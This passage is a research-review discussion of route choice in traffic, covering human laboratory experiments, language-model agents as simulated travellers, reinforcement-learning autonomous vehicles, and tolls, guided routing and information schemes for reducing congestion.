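The subjects also did not simply randomise as they would in the game's mixed equilibrium, where everyone takes the main road with probability 68%. That would have produced 72% more road changes than the researchers observed. In every session, subjects who changed road more often tended to earn less.

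The subjects responded to a bad trip in two opposite ways. A direct responder leaves a road after a slow trip and stays after a quick one. A contrary responder does the reverse, expecting a quick road to attract a crowd and a slow one to empty. To tell them apart, the researchers counted how often each subject changed or stayed after payoffs below and above the equilibrium payoff, and computed

Q = (a·d − b·c) / (a·d + b·c)

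where a is the number of changes after a bad payoff, b the number of changes after a good one, c the number of stays after a bad one and d the number of stays after a good one. Q is 1 for a perfectly direct responder and −1 for a perfectly contrary one. With cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5, 44% of subjects were direct, 14% contrary and 42% neither.

If every driver were a direct responder, they would all leave a slow road at once and jam the other. Contrary responders offset part of that movement.

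The researchers also simulated players who learned by the payoff-sum model and could choose among four options: the main road, the side road, the direct rule and the contrary rule. They tried 12,100 sets of starting scores, and one set matched the experiments on all six statistics they compared. This is a weak test, because they chose the scores to fit the same data. But the simulated players all started identical and many developed different habits, so the two kinds of responder need not reflect two kinds of personality.

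### Which models fit

In *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested many more kinds of road. They recruited 312 students at Tianjin University for eight scenarios, each with two or three routes. Groups had 16 members, or 24 in one scenario, and nearly every session lasted 75 to 110 rounds. The students did not know the travel-time formulas, but after each round they saw how long every route had taken.

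Traffic again averaged close to equilibrium but never settled. In one scenario, the routes carried an average of 10.9 and 5.1 students, compared with 11 and 5 at equilibrium. These fluctuations add more to average travel time when time rises faster than traffic. In the scenario with 24 students, time rose with the square of traffic. The smallest route carried close to its equilibrium number of students on average, but its average time was 78 units instead of 70, because a crowded round added more time than a quiet round saved.

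The individual choices contradict two simple models. Perfectly rational people would never leave a route that had just been quicker. Under plain logit choice, half of the users would switch whenever the two routes had taken equally long. In the scenario with 11 users on one route and 5 on the other at equilibrium, people were reluctant to switch, especially from the larger route. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 17% of those on the larger route and 33% of those on the smaller one switched after equal times. When their own route had been 20 units slower, 27% left the larger route and 48% left the smaller one.

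Qi and colleagues therefore gave each route i an attraction η(i) between 0 and 1. A share η(i) of its users stay without thinking. The rest choose again by logit, but treat each route's travel time c(i) as if it were only (1 − η(i))·c(i). The chance of switching from route i to route j is then

p(i→j) = (1 − η(i)) · exp(−θ(1 − η(j))·c(j)) / sum over all routes k of exp(−θ(1 − η(k))·c(k))

where θ plays the part of λ. They compared this with a version in which attraction affects only the tendency to stay, and with one in which that tendency is the same for every route.

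The full model scored best in seven of the eight scenarios on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In the eighth, which had two identical routes, a single tendency to stay was enough to describe the choices. When the researchers fitted the models to three quarters of the data and predicted the rest, the full model did best in only five scenarios, including all three with three routes. A simpler version narrowly beat it in the others. A preference for a route is hard to distinguish from a habit of staying on it when there are only two routes.

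The formula gives the average share of people who switch, so traffic calculated from it settles down, whereas traffic in the laboratory kept fluctuating. In *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023), Qi and colleagues let each simulated traveller switch or stay independently, using the probabilities from the formula. The simulated traffic then fluctuated much as the laboratory traffic did, and after refitting, the model also reproduced a session from Selten's experiment. At the switching rates above, chance alone would typically change the number of people on a route by about 1.6 from one round to the next.

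Fluctuations in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to city traffic. When drivers choose independently, a thousand times as many drivers produce swings only about 32 times as large, so as a share of traffic the swings shrink from a tenth to a fraction of a percent. Large daily swings in a city would need another cause, such as weather, roadworks or thousands of drivers reacting to the same message.

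### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

In 2009, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested whether people's route choices produce Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip worse. Each group of 18 subjects played 40 rounds with the new road and 40 without it. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes the design and results and uses them as a benchmark for language models.

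Each of the two original routes has one segment that costs each user a fixed 210 points and another that costs each user 10 points for every person on it. At equilibrium, 9 of the 18 people take each route and pay 300 points each. A free bridge then lets people combine the two variable-cost segments. Even with all 18 people on it, a variable-cost segment costs each user only 180 points, so the bridge route is always cheaper than either original route. At equilibrium, everyone takes the bridge route and pays 360 points.

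Without the bridge, the 18 subjects split almost evenly between the two routes, with averages of 9.02 and 8.98. With the bridge, an average of 14.8 took the route that crossed it. Choices moved closer to equilibrium over the rounds, and the order in which subjects faced the networks made no difference. The paradox therefore occurs when people play for money, at least on a network small enough to understand at a glance.

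The subjects who stayed off the bridge acted against their own interests, but their mistake helped the group, as errors do on Pigou's roads. At the average traffic levels, a trip cost roughly 336 points, less than the 360 at equilibrium but more than the 300 it would have cost if the bridge had never opened.

### Language models in the same games

Researchers hope to use language models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects, and software that chooses routes for people may come to rely on such models. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o choose routes on Rapoport's two networks for 40 rounds, with instructions adapted from those the human subjects had read.

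A language model does not remember earlier rounds unless the prompt includes them, so the experimenter has to decide how to present the history. The researchers tried eight formats. The prompt contained either the full transcript or a summary, either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and either the agent's payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route. The average number of agents on the bridge route was:

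| History given to each agent | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices and payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices and regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The equilibrium is 18, and Rapoport's subjects averaged 14.8. The same model could therefore seem to ignore a dominant route or choose it almost every time, depending on how the researchers described earlier rounds. The format that brought play closest to equilibrium did not bring it closest to human play, so a simulation can be too rational to represent people.

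On the network without the bridge, the crowd kept moving from one route to the other when agents had full transcripts, so only about 15% of them were on the emptier route in a typical round. With summaries the figure was about 40%, against 50% at equilibrium. Averages over all rounds don't show these swings, because each route carried about 9 agents on average in nearly every format.

In a simulation in *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), 40 agents chose between two routes each day for 20 days. The first route took 20 + 3n minutes and the second took 40 + n, where n is the number of agents on that route. On the first day, all of them took the first route. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on the first and 25 on the second, both routes took 65 minutes, and no agent switched routes again. This split is the exact user equilibrium, and no human group in the experiments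 above stayed at one.

The prompts contributed to the result by telling the agents to be reluctant to change and to remember that others were adjusting too. In a companion test on departure times, agents without the instruction about reluctance converged more slowly or not at all. The paper does not name the language model, so nobody can check whether another one would behave the same way.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) revisits LLMTraveler, an earlier study in which most language models came within 10% of the equilibrium travel time, and GPT-4o within 1.33%. In the new simulation, 16 travellers following a choice rule estimated from DeepSeek's answers came within 4.7% of equilibrium but constantly kept switching routes around it. The agents in the earlier study tended to stay on their route, but DeepSeek showed almost no such tendency.

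*AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated far more agents, with 11,793 running the small model Qwen3.5-9B on a version of the Sioux Falls network. Over 100 simulated days, the agents adjusted their departure times while their route choices remained stable. The study ran each configuration only once, so it is better evidence that such simulations are feasible than that they resemble real commuting.

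### When every agent reads the same warning

People differ from one another in ways that copies of a model may not. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested the consequences on two identical roads, each taking 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of travellers on it. An even split takes 60 minutes, and 50 travellers who toss coins average 60.8. The researchers ran 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini for 60 rounds, ten times for each of four daily messages:

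| Daily message to all agents | Average trip (minutes) | Average share on the busier road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 73% |
| A tip naming yesterday's quieter road | 64 | 63% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 97% |

With no message, the agents behaved like direct responders. Nearly all of them left the slow road each day and crowded onto the other one. With the warning, they behaved like contrary responders and stayed on the jammed road as if they expected everyone else to leave. At a split of 47 to 3, any of the 47 agents on the jammed road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching, so the split was far from an equilibrium. It lasted even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

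Standard learning models do not capture this behaviour. Seeing yesterday's travel times made the roads less balanced when simulated travellers learned by logit choice, but more balanced with the GPT agents. The learning model also cannot represent the warning.

The jam depended on both the model and the wording. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less after the warning, but they did not settle on one road, and neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning shortened the average trip from 95 minutes to 86. Giving agents different messages helped much more. When 5 agents in a group of 20 received the warning and the other 15 received travel times, the average was 65 minutes, lower than when all 20 received the warning or all 20 received travel times.

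Twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split between the roads, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. In another 24 groups, people shared the roads with agents. The larger the share of agents, the less evenly traffic was split and the more often people took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The whole group averaged about 71 minutes, well below the 95 minutes for groups made up only of agents. But people who let an agent choose for them would have spent almost twice as long on the road as those who chose for themselves.

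## Vehicles that learn routes at the same time

A driverless car could learn its route by trial and error, with the negative of each day's travel time as its reward. A single car can learn this way fairly easily because the traffic around it stays about the same. When many cars learn at once, each car's rewards depend on the others' choices, which keep changing.

### A moving target

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated about the simplest possible case. Every day, 22 drivers travel between the same two places by a short route or a long one. Vehicles on the short route must give way where the two meet. If everyone takes the short route, nobody has to give way, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long route, it takes 65.9 seconds. Both outcomes are user equilibria, because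 a driver who alone went back to the short route would have to wait at the junction for a stream of vehicles with priority. The system optimum is for everyone to take the short route. (One passage in the paper gives that label to the long route, but the measured travel times show that this is a slip.)

Suppose that ten of the drivers switch to vehicles that learn, while the other 12 keep to the short route:

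1. The vehicles do not know which route is better, so at first they try both.
2. Those on the long route hold up those on the short route, which therefore seems slower than it would be if all ten used it.
3. Each vehicle adjusts to the times it has recorded. If some move to the long route, they hold up the rest even more.
4. The earlier times no longer describe the roads, so every vehicle has to learn again, and its new choices put the others' records out of date.

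An independent learner treats the other vehicles as if they were part of the road. During training, developers can instead use a common program that evaluates each vehicle's decisions using data from all of them. After training, each vehicle acts only on what it can observe itself. A single program could also choose routes for the whole fleet, so that no vehicle would have to adapt to others whose behaviour keeps changing as they learn. But ten vehicles choosing between two routes have 1,024 possible combinations, and the number doubles with each extra vehicle.

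### Ten learners on two roads

When Psarou and colleagues replaced one driver with a learning vehicle, it quickly found the best route with every algorithm they tried. They then replaced ten drivers and trained the vehicles for 8,000 simulated days with each of seven algorithms. The average trip after training, in seconds, was:

| | Everyone starts on the short route | Everyone starts on the long route |
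|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| The other five algorithms | 67.0 to 71.8 | 68.5 to 71.3 |

The vehicles learned to follow the crowd only with IPPO and MAPPO. This took about 1,000 days on the long route and about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years of daily commuting, on the short one. With the other five algorithms, the vehicles kept splitting roughly evenly between the routes, so the average trip was slower than if everyone had taken the long route. Some algorithms failed with as few as four learning vehicles.

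The two successful algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, learn only from recent trips and limit how far one update can change a vehicle's behaviour. The five that failed also learn from a store of older experience, much of it gathered when the other vehicles were behaving differently. Sharing information in training did not separate success from failure, because both groups include algorithms whose vehicles share information, as in MAPPO, and algorithms whose vehicles learn independently, as in IPPO.

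In runs that started from the short route, each remaining human driver lost 12 or 13 hours over the whole period with the two successful algorithms, and 33 to 36 hours with the others. This averages 5 to 16 seconds a day, on trips of less than a minute.

The researchers also let the human drivers adapt, by switching route with a probability of 10%. Even with IPPO and MAPPO, traffic then drifted from the short route towards the long one, and the average trip took more than 70 seconds. More centralised versions of the two algorithms learned faster in some cases, but when traffic started on the short route, the average trip ended up at 75.2 seconds. These versions might also require travellers to disclose their destinations.

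### Three real street networks

Two roads with a give-way sign could be an unusually difficult case, so *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark built from 29 real road networks, 28 of them around Paris, with realistic trips. It reports results for three towns, in which 40% of drivers switched to learning vehicles. Each vehicle chose from four routes and trained for 6,000 simulated days.

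The average trips of the learning vehicles, in minutes, were:

| Town | All drivers before the switch | Best learning algorithm | Fastest route on empty roads | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult (222 drivers) | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins (523) | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt (1,035) | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

Of the four algorithms, only QMIX beat the human times, and only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs. In Provins, QMIX did worse than random choice. MAPPO, which had come closest to the optimum on the two roads, ended near random choice in Provins and Ingolstadt. In all three towns, every algorithm did worse than the simple rule of taking whichever route would be fastest if the roads were empty, which requires no learning.

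Extending QMIX's training to 20,000 days hardly changed its results. When learning vehicles replaced every driver in St. Arnoult, none of the algorithms beat the empty-road rule. Akman and colleagues report that in every case where some human drivers remained, those drivers had longer trips.

### Selfish, social, altruistic and malicious vehicles

A developer can reward a vehicle for more than its own speed. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested six aims for the reward in a simulation of Csömör, a small Hungarian town, where 377 of 1,200 drivers switched to learning vehicles. The human drivers stuck to their habits while the vehicles trained, and then both groups adapted to each other for 2,000 simulated days.

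Four of the aims changed average travel times as follows:

| Aim of the vehicles | Learning vehicles | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social: half own trip, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: shorten everyone's average trip | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious: lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

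Selfish vehicles gained by crowding onto the best routes, which pushed some people onto worse ones. Social vehicles behaved almost identically to selfish ones. Malicious vehicles slowed people down but lost far more time themselves.

The altruistic vehicles aimed to shorten travel times for all traffic, but traffic as a whole became 7% slower. The problem was probably how they learned, rather than altruism itself. Each altruistic vehicle's reward was the average travel time of all traffic within about five minutes of its departure. One vehicle's route barely changes that average, so the vehicle could learn very little from the reward about whether it had chosen well.

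### Charging each vehicle for the delay it causes

A developer can solve that problem by calculating each vehicle's own effect on the others. After each simulated day, the computer reruns the day without vehicle i, keeping everyone else's departure time and route the same. The vehicle's reward is then

r(i) = −e(i) − β·m(i)

m(i) = sum over all other vehicles j of [e(j) with i present − e(j) with i removed]

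where e is travel time and β sets how much the delay to others counts. This m(i) is a simulated version of the delay x·t′(x) that an extra driver imposes on a congested road.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, first tried this on the short and long routes. On one sampled day, a vehicle on the short route would have arrived 21 seconds sooner without one of the vehicles that had priority over it, and 9.6 seconds sooner without another, even though that one had set off later. An ordinary reward does not penalise those two vehicles for the delay they caused.

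With the added term, ten learning vehicles came close to the optimum after about 100 days. Their average trip time fell from 62–66 seconds, depending on the algorithm, to 58–59 seconds, and the human drivers' average fell from 64–70 seconds to about 51.

This network is a favourable test because the vehicles' own interests did not conflict with everyone's. With the other drivers fixed on the short route, the only equilibrium was also the system optimum. The researchers could therefore use a very large weight, β = 200. They also compressed each delay to a number below 1, so a delay of 21 seconds counted little more than one of 2 seconds. Even so, delaying one other vehicle by a few seconds reduced a vehicle's reward by more than its own entire trip did.

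On the St. Arnoult network, where the two interests conflict, the gain was tiny. Six of ten learning vehicles had shorter trips than with selfish rewards, but one of them accounted for nearly all of the group's 7-second saving. Total travel time for all 111 drivers fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,494, well within the variation between runs.

A larger test gave clearer results. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), 40% of the 1,035 drivers in Ingolstadt switched to learning vehicles, which trained for 10,000 days. Travel times changed as follows compared with the period before the switch:

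| Reward | Human drivers | Learning vehicles | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only (β = 0) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| With delay to others (β = 0.1) | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |

The added term removed more than a third of the harm to human drivers, an effect about three times the variation between runs. The learning vehicles gained an extra 0.05 points, which is too small to be meaningful, but they lost nothing. Results in Provins followed the same pattern.

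Raising the weight on others to β = 0.2 gained human drivers another 0.1 points, but the learning vehicles lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. The simulated human drivers kept to fixed habits, so their reactions cannot explain the losses. Noise is a likelier cause, because m(i) adds up small changes in the trips of a thousand other vehicles.

In this study, even the selfish vehicles had shorter travel times than the earlier human drivers, whereas those in the URB benchmark did not. The two studies used different algorithms. The simulated people in URB also always took the route they expected to be fastest, while those here sometimes chose a slower one, which left more room for improvement. URB also compared the vehicles with the average of all earlier drivers, not with the drivers they replaced.

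The method takes a lot of computation, since 414 vehicles and 10,000 days require 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues cut this by about 40% by charging only the 40% of vehicles whose choices affected traffic most, and kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. But when they charged only the most influential 10%, those vehicles' trips became 0.18% longer than before the switch, while the other learning vehicles' trips became 4.21% shorter. An owner would therefore prefer that other vehicles be charged instead of their own.

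Considerate vehicles can even make traffic worse if selfish drivers react to them. In the Braess network described earlier, with the link open and 6,000 drivers, each narrow road carries 4,500 vehicles and every trip takes 90 minutes. Suppose the network also had a bypass that always takes 100 minutes. A vehicle on one of the old routes spends 90 minutes travelling and adds 45 minutes in total to other people's trips, so an altruistic vehicle would choose the bypass, where it delays nobody. But if 100 vehicles do this, selfish drivers shift towards the link until the narrow roads are as full as before. The altruists' trips then take 10 minutes longer, and everyone else's still take 90 minutes.

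Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, derive conditions under which altruistic vehicles reduce, increase or do not change total travel time. Altruistic vehicles make no difference if all routes would take equally long on empty roads, and they never increase total travel time if the network is a chain of places joined by parallel roads. In a modified Braess network with a direct road, total travel time rose with the share of altruistic traffic until that share reached about 5%. A reward that works for a whole fleet could therefore increase total travel time while the fleet is small.

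### Groups that leave an equilibrium together

At a user equilibrium, no driver gains by switching routes alone, but a group might gain by switching together. An equilibrium is called strong if no group can make all its members better off this way. The equilibrium with 4,000 drivers in Braess's network is not strong, because they would all arrive sooner if they agreed to avoid the link. Human commuters have no practical way to agree on this, but connected vehicles might.

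A smaller group can gain at other people's expense. In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) simulated ten connected vehicles and five human drivers choosing between two routes that meet at traffic lights. At first everyone takes the shorter route, and this arrangement is both an equilibrium and the system optimum. But the lights adapt to traffic. If at least two vehicles take the longer route, its green phase grows from 19 seconds to 31, and the shorter route's shrinks from 21 to 9.

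One vehicle that switches alone does not trigger the change and loses time. Three that switch together trigger it and gain:

| Vehicle | Before (seconds) | After three switch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (switches) | 58 | 52 |
| 5 (switches) | 59 | 52 |
| 6 (switches) | 59 | 57 |
| 0 (stays) | 27 | 77 |
| Average of all ten connected vehicles | 48.3 | 56.6 |

The human drivers, all still on the first route, also have longer trips on average. Vehicle 0 can then cut its trip from 77 seconds to 53 by following the group, after which no connected vehicle gains by switching alone. The three original members are still better off than at the start, but the ten connected vehicles now average 54.4 seconds, 6 seconds more than before. One human driver can also shorten their trip by following the group, and even then no connected vehicle gains by switching alone.

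With fixed lights, no group could have gained by moving to the empty route. The last member of the group to drive along it would be at least as fast if it switched alone, and at equilibrium no vehicle gains by switching alone. With adaptive lights, Psarou and colleagues found 244 combinations of signal settings and traffic in which a group could gain. All used the same small two-route layout, so they do not show how often this would happen in a city.

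To organise such a group, a vehicle needs the travel time of each trip under every combination of routes. The researchers suggest that a fleet operator could estimate these times in overnight simulations if it knew people's trips and how the signals work.

### From simulation to real streets

Nearly all of these simulations come from one research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków and use the same traffic simulator, SUMO. Every simulated driver makes the same trip at the same time each day and chooses a route once, before setting off, whereas real people skip days, leave late and change route on the way. The simulated people follow simple rules, and in most experiments they stop learning once the driverless vehicles arrive. The URB tests include only one fleet, although several competing fleets could share a city.

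If developers could train vehicles fully in simulation, the 6,000 days of bad routing during training would not affect other drivers. In their study of the two roads, Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough for this, so vehicles would have to keep learning in real traffic.

The simulations may also miss some benefits. URB gives driverless vehicles the same driving style as people to isolate the effect of route choice. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes work in which even a small share of vehicles with learned driving behaviour let more traffic through.

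None of these researchers reports a deployed fleet whose vehicles learn routes this way. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski mention Waymo and Apollo Go only as robotaxi operators that might be able to organise groups like the simulated one.

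## Tolls, guided vehicles and traffic information

A developer can include the delay a vehicle causes in its reward. A city cannot reprogram human drivers, but it can charge them, route some of the vehicles itself, or change what drivers know. Pigou's example of two roads offers a simple way to compare these approaches. One road takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. Without intervention, everyone takes the second road and the average trip takes an hour. An even split would cut the average to 0.75 hours.

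### Charging for delay

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay that the driver adds to other people's trips. On a road with travel time t(x), that delay is x·t′(x), as shown earlier. If the toll is measured in time, a driver on the road now faces a cost of

t(x) + x·t′(x)

This is the slope of x·t(x), the total time drivers spend on the road. With large flows, the function Φ from Rosenthal's proof therefore equals total travel time. Drivers still switch routes only to reduce their own cost, but they now end up at the system optimum.

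The travel time on Pigou's variable road is t(x) = x, so the slope is 1 and the toll is x. Drivers stop switching when x + x = 1, which gives x = 0.5 and a toll worth half an hour. A fixed toll of 0.5 has the same effect, because x + 0.5 = 1 also gives x = 0.5.

The toll alone makes no driver better off. Those on the variable road spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the rest still spend an hour. Averaged over all drivers, the revenue is worth a quarter of an hour each, so if the city shares it out equally, everyone's net cost falls to three quarters of an hour. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) cites a more general result from 2006 that, if payments count as a loss, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement on any network with linear travel times.

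### When the toll is wrong

A fixed toll requires a traffic forecast, unlike a toll that adjusts continuously to traffic. In an example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, a planner expects only a quarter of the actual number of drivers on Pigou's two roads and sets a toll of 0.25 on the variable road. Three quarters of the drivers then take that road, and the average trip takes 0.8125 hours instead of the optimal 0.75. A toll of 0.5 would have been right for any number of drivers, because it deters nobody when traffic is light and keeps the variable road from filling beyond the best level when traffic is heavy.

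The researchers prove that tolls with this property exist if travel time on every road rises with the same power of traffic, as in the US Bureau of Public Roads' formula, although some may have to be negative. For any other kind of travel-time curve, they give a two-road network where no such tolls exist.

Their condition gives a toll worth 22.5 minutes on the new link of the Braess network described earlier, where the narrow roads take one minute per hundred drivers and the wide roads take 45 minutes. This toll produces the system optimum at any level of demand. Marginal-cost tolls fixed for the wrong demand can make trips on this network longer. A planner who expects 9,000 drivers sets a toll worth 45 minutes on each narrow road. If only 2,000 drivers turn up, none of them uses the link, and their trips take 55 minutes instead of the 40 they would take without tolls.

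Tolls are also charged in money, and people value time differently. Suppose a planner assumes that everyone values an hour at $20 and charges $10 on Pigou's variable road. If 70% of drivers actually value an hour at $40, the toll is equivalent to only 15 minutes for them, and they all stay on that road. The other 30% move to the slower road, and the average trip takes 0.79 hours. That is still shorter than the one-hour average without a toll, but the drivers who move are those who would pay least to save time, and they often have less money. Non-tradable credits are an alternative that does not depend on wealth.

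On a more complicated network, tolls can lengthen the average trip when drivers differ in how much they care about money. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) adds a three-hour bypass to a Braess network. Without tolls, drivers ignore both the bypass and the link, and every trip takes two hours. Marginal-cost tolls are then charged on the two narrow roads. Half the drivers do not care about money, and they use the link to take both narrow roads, which still takes two hours. The other half take the bypass to avoid paying, so the average trip rises to 2.5 hours. With these exact numbers other equilibria are possible too, but if the bypass took slightly less than three hours, this would be the only one.

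Brown and Marden study rules that set each road's toll using only that road's traffic and travel-time curve. They prove that if such a rule improves the worst case across all networks, and drivers differ enough in how much they mind paying, it must make traffic worse on some network. The result does not show how likely this is in a real city. On parallel roads, some tolls never make traffic worse, and these are variants of the marginal-cost toll. A planner who knows the whole network and every driver's value of time can also calculate fixed tolls that work.

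*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) shows that pricing can still produce the optimum when travellers value destinations differently, as long as they all weigh delay against money in the same way. It uses marginal-cost prices, with an added price wherever capacity is strictly limited.

### Routing part of the traffic

A planner who controls some vehicles can send them where they help most and let everyone else respond. This is called Stackelberg routing, after an economic model in which one firm moves first. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* traces its use on networks to a 1997 paper by Korilis and colleagues.

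If the planner of Pigou's roads controls half the vehicles, it sends them all down the one-hour road. The other drivers take the variable road, which now needs only half an hour, and the average is 0.75. If the planner controls a quarter, the average is 0.25·1 + 0.75·0.75 = 0.8125. The outcomes match those of the two tolls, but different people bear the cost:

| | Share on variable road | Average trip (hours) | Who takes the one-hour road |
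|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 1.00 | Nobody |
| Toll worth 0.5 hours | 50% | 0.75 | Drivers who prefer not to pay |
| Toll worth 0.25 hours | 75% | 0.8125 | Drivers who prefer not to pay |
| Planner routes half | 50% | 0.75 | Guided vehicles |
| Planner routes a quarter | 75% | 0.8125 | Guided vehicles |

Pigou's roads are a favourable case for the method, because no independent driver chooses the one-hour road and so every guided vehicle sent there reduces congestion on the other. The first section's pair of roads is less favourable, because half the traffic is already on the 20-minute road at equilibrium. As with the large fleet in that section, a planner who controls half the vehicles or fewer achieves nothing, and must control three quarters to reach the optimum.

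Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, study a network of any shape shared by human drivers and autonomous cars. They adapt the SCALE strategy, which spreads the guided vehicles over the routes in the same proportions as the system optimum. For linear travel times, they prove an upper bound on the price of anarchy that is lower than without guidance. Spreading the vehicles sends fewer of them onto slow routes but can waste some of the planner's control. On Pigou's roads, guiding half the vehicles with SCALE leaves half of the guided ones on the variable road, so the average travel time is 0.8125 instead of the optimal 0.75.

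### Taking turns on the slow road

Guided passengers on Pigou's roads spend an hour while everyone else spends 30 minutes, so few people would volunteer. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that drivers who make the same trip take turns on the slower route. In its smallest example, three drivers who choose for themselves each need 5 minutes. A coordinated plan gives two of them 3 minutes and the third 6. If a different driver takes the slow route each day, everyone averages 4 minutes over three days, and traffic is optimal every day.

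Such a cycle always exists. The planner can arrange the drivers in a circle, assign each route to a block of adjacent places, and move every driver one place each day. After as many days as there are drivers, all drivers have spent the same number of days on any given route. The planner can sometimes equalize travel times sooner. For example, if 18 drivers share three routes, with 4 on a 15-minute route, 6 on a 14-minute route and 8 on a 9-minute route, the average is 12 minutes and the basic cycle takes 18 days. Because all three group sizes are even numbers, moving drivers two places a day shortens the cycle to nine days. The planner can also pair the four drivers on the 15-minute route with four on the 9-minute route and have each pair swap routes daily, so that those eight drivers all average 12 minutes after two days. The other ten drivers need five days to reach the same average.

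In a model of Barcelona with 2,078 combinations of origin and destination, the median cycle lasted 11 days, but 5% lasted more than 90 and the longest took 777. A simpler rule gives tomorrow's fastest routes to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It does not always reach exact equality, but it cut the researchers' measure of inequality by 84% in five days. That measure squares the time differences, so the differences themselves shrank by less than 84%. Optimal routing also saves only about 2% of travel time in Barcelona, and between 1% and 4% across the five networks tested, according to the paper's table.

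Rotation only evens out travel times among drivers with the same origin and destination, so it also cannot help when the optimum makes the average trip between those two points slower. In Barcelona, this happened for 17.5% of origin–destination pairs.

Drivers who do gain from the scheme could still be tempted to leave it. Hoffmann and colleagues call it a cyclical user equilibrium because everyone does better than in the old equilibrium, but one driver leaving does not bring the old equilibrium back. If everyone on Pigou's roads alternates, the average trip takes 45 minutes, and one driver who takes the variable road every day needs only 30. The researchers mention expelling drivers who disobey, but this driver could keep using the variable road and would not be hurt unless so many people left that the scheme collapsed. A stable scheme would need a stronger penalty, vehicles whose passengers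 cannot override the route, or some goodwill. *Emergence of cooperation and a fair system optimum in road networks*, a 2018 simulation study, found that drivers could hold a simple network at the optimum by alternating routes if they were altruistic to some degree.

### When knowing more makes traffic worse

Learning about a new route can make drivers' trips longer. Suppose only half of the 4,000 drivers in the Braess network know about the added link. The informed drivers all use it and arrive in 60 minutes, while the others take 75. If a navigation app then shows the link to the other half, they start using it too, and every trip takes 80 minutes.

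*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) identifies the networks on which the paradox can occur. It cannot occur on a network made of sections joined end to end if every route through a section includes at least one road that no other route through that section uses. On any other network, some set of travel-time curves produces it. Few real road networks have the simple structure that prevents the paradox, so the researchers conclude that it is hard to rule out in practice. They do not estimate how often it occurs.

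*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combined GPS data on trips with routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom to simulate traffic. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they did so only when few drivers used them, and the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more drivers followed the advice.

### Telling drivers different things

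A planner who knows more than the drivers can use that knowledge to spread them out. Suppose an accident adds 1.5 hours to Pigou's variable road on half of all days, and drivers cannot see it before they set off.

If the planner announces every accident on the variable road, drivers take the other road on bad days and spend an hour on it. On good days, as *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) describes, they all crowd onto the variable road, which then also takes an hour. If the planner announces nothing, a quarter of drivers risk the variable road, and the average travel time over all days is still an hour.

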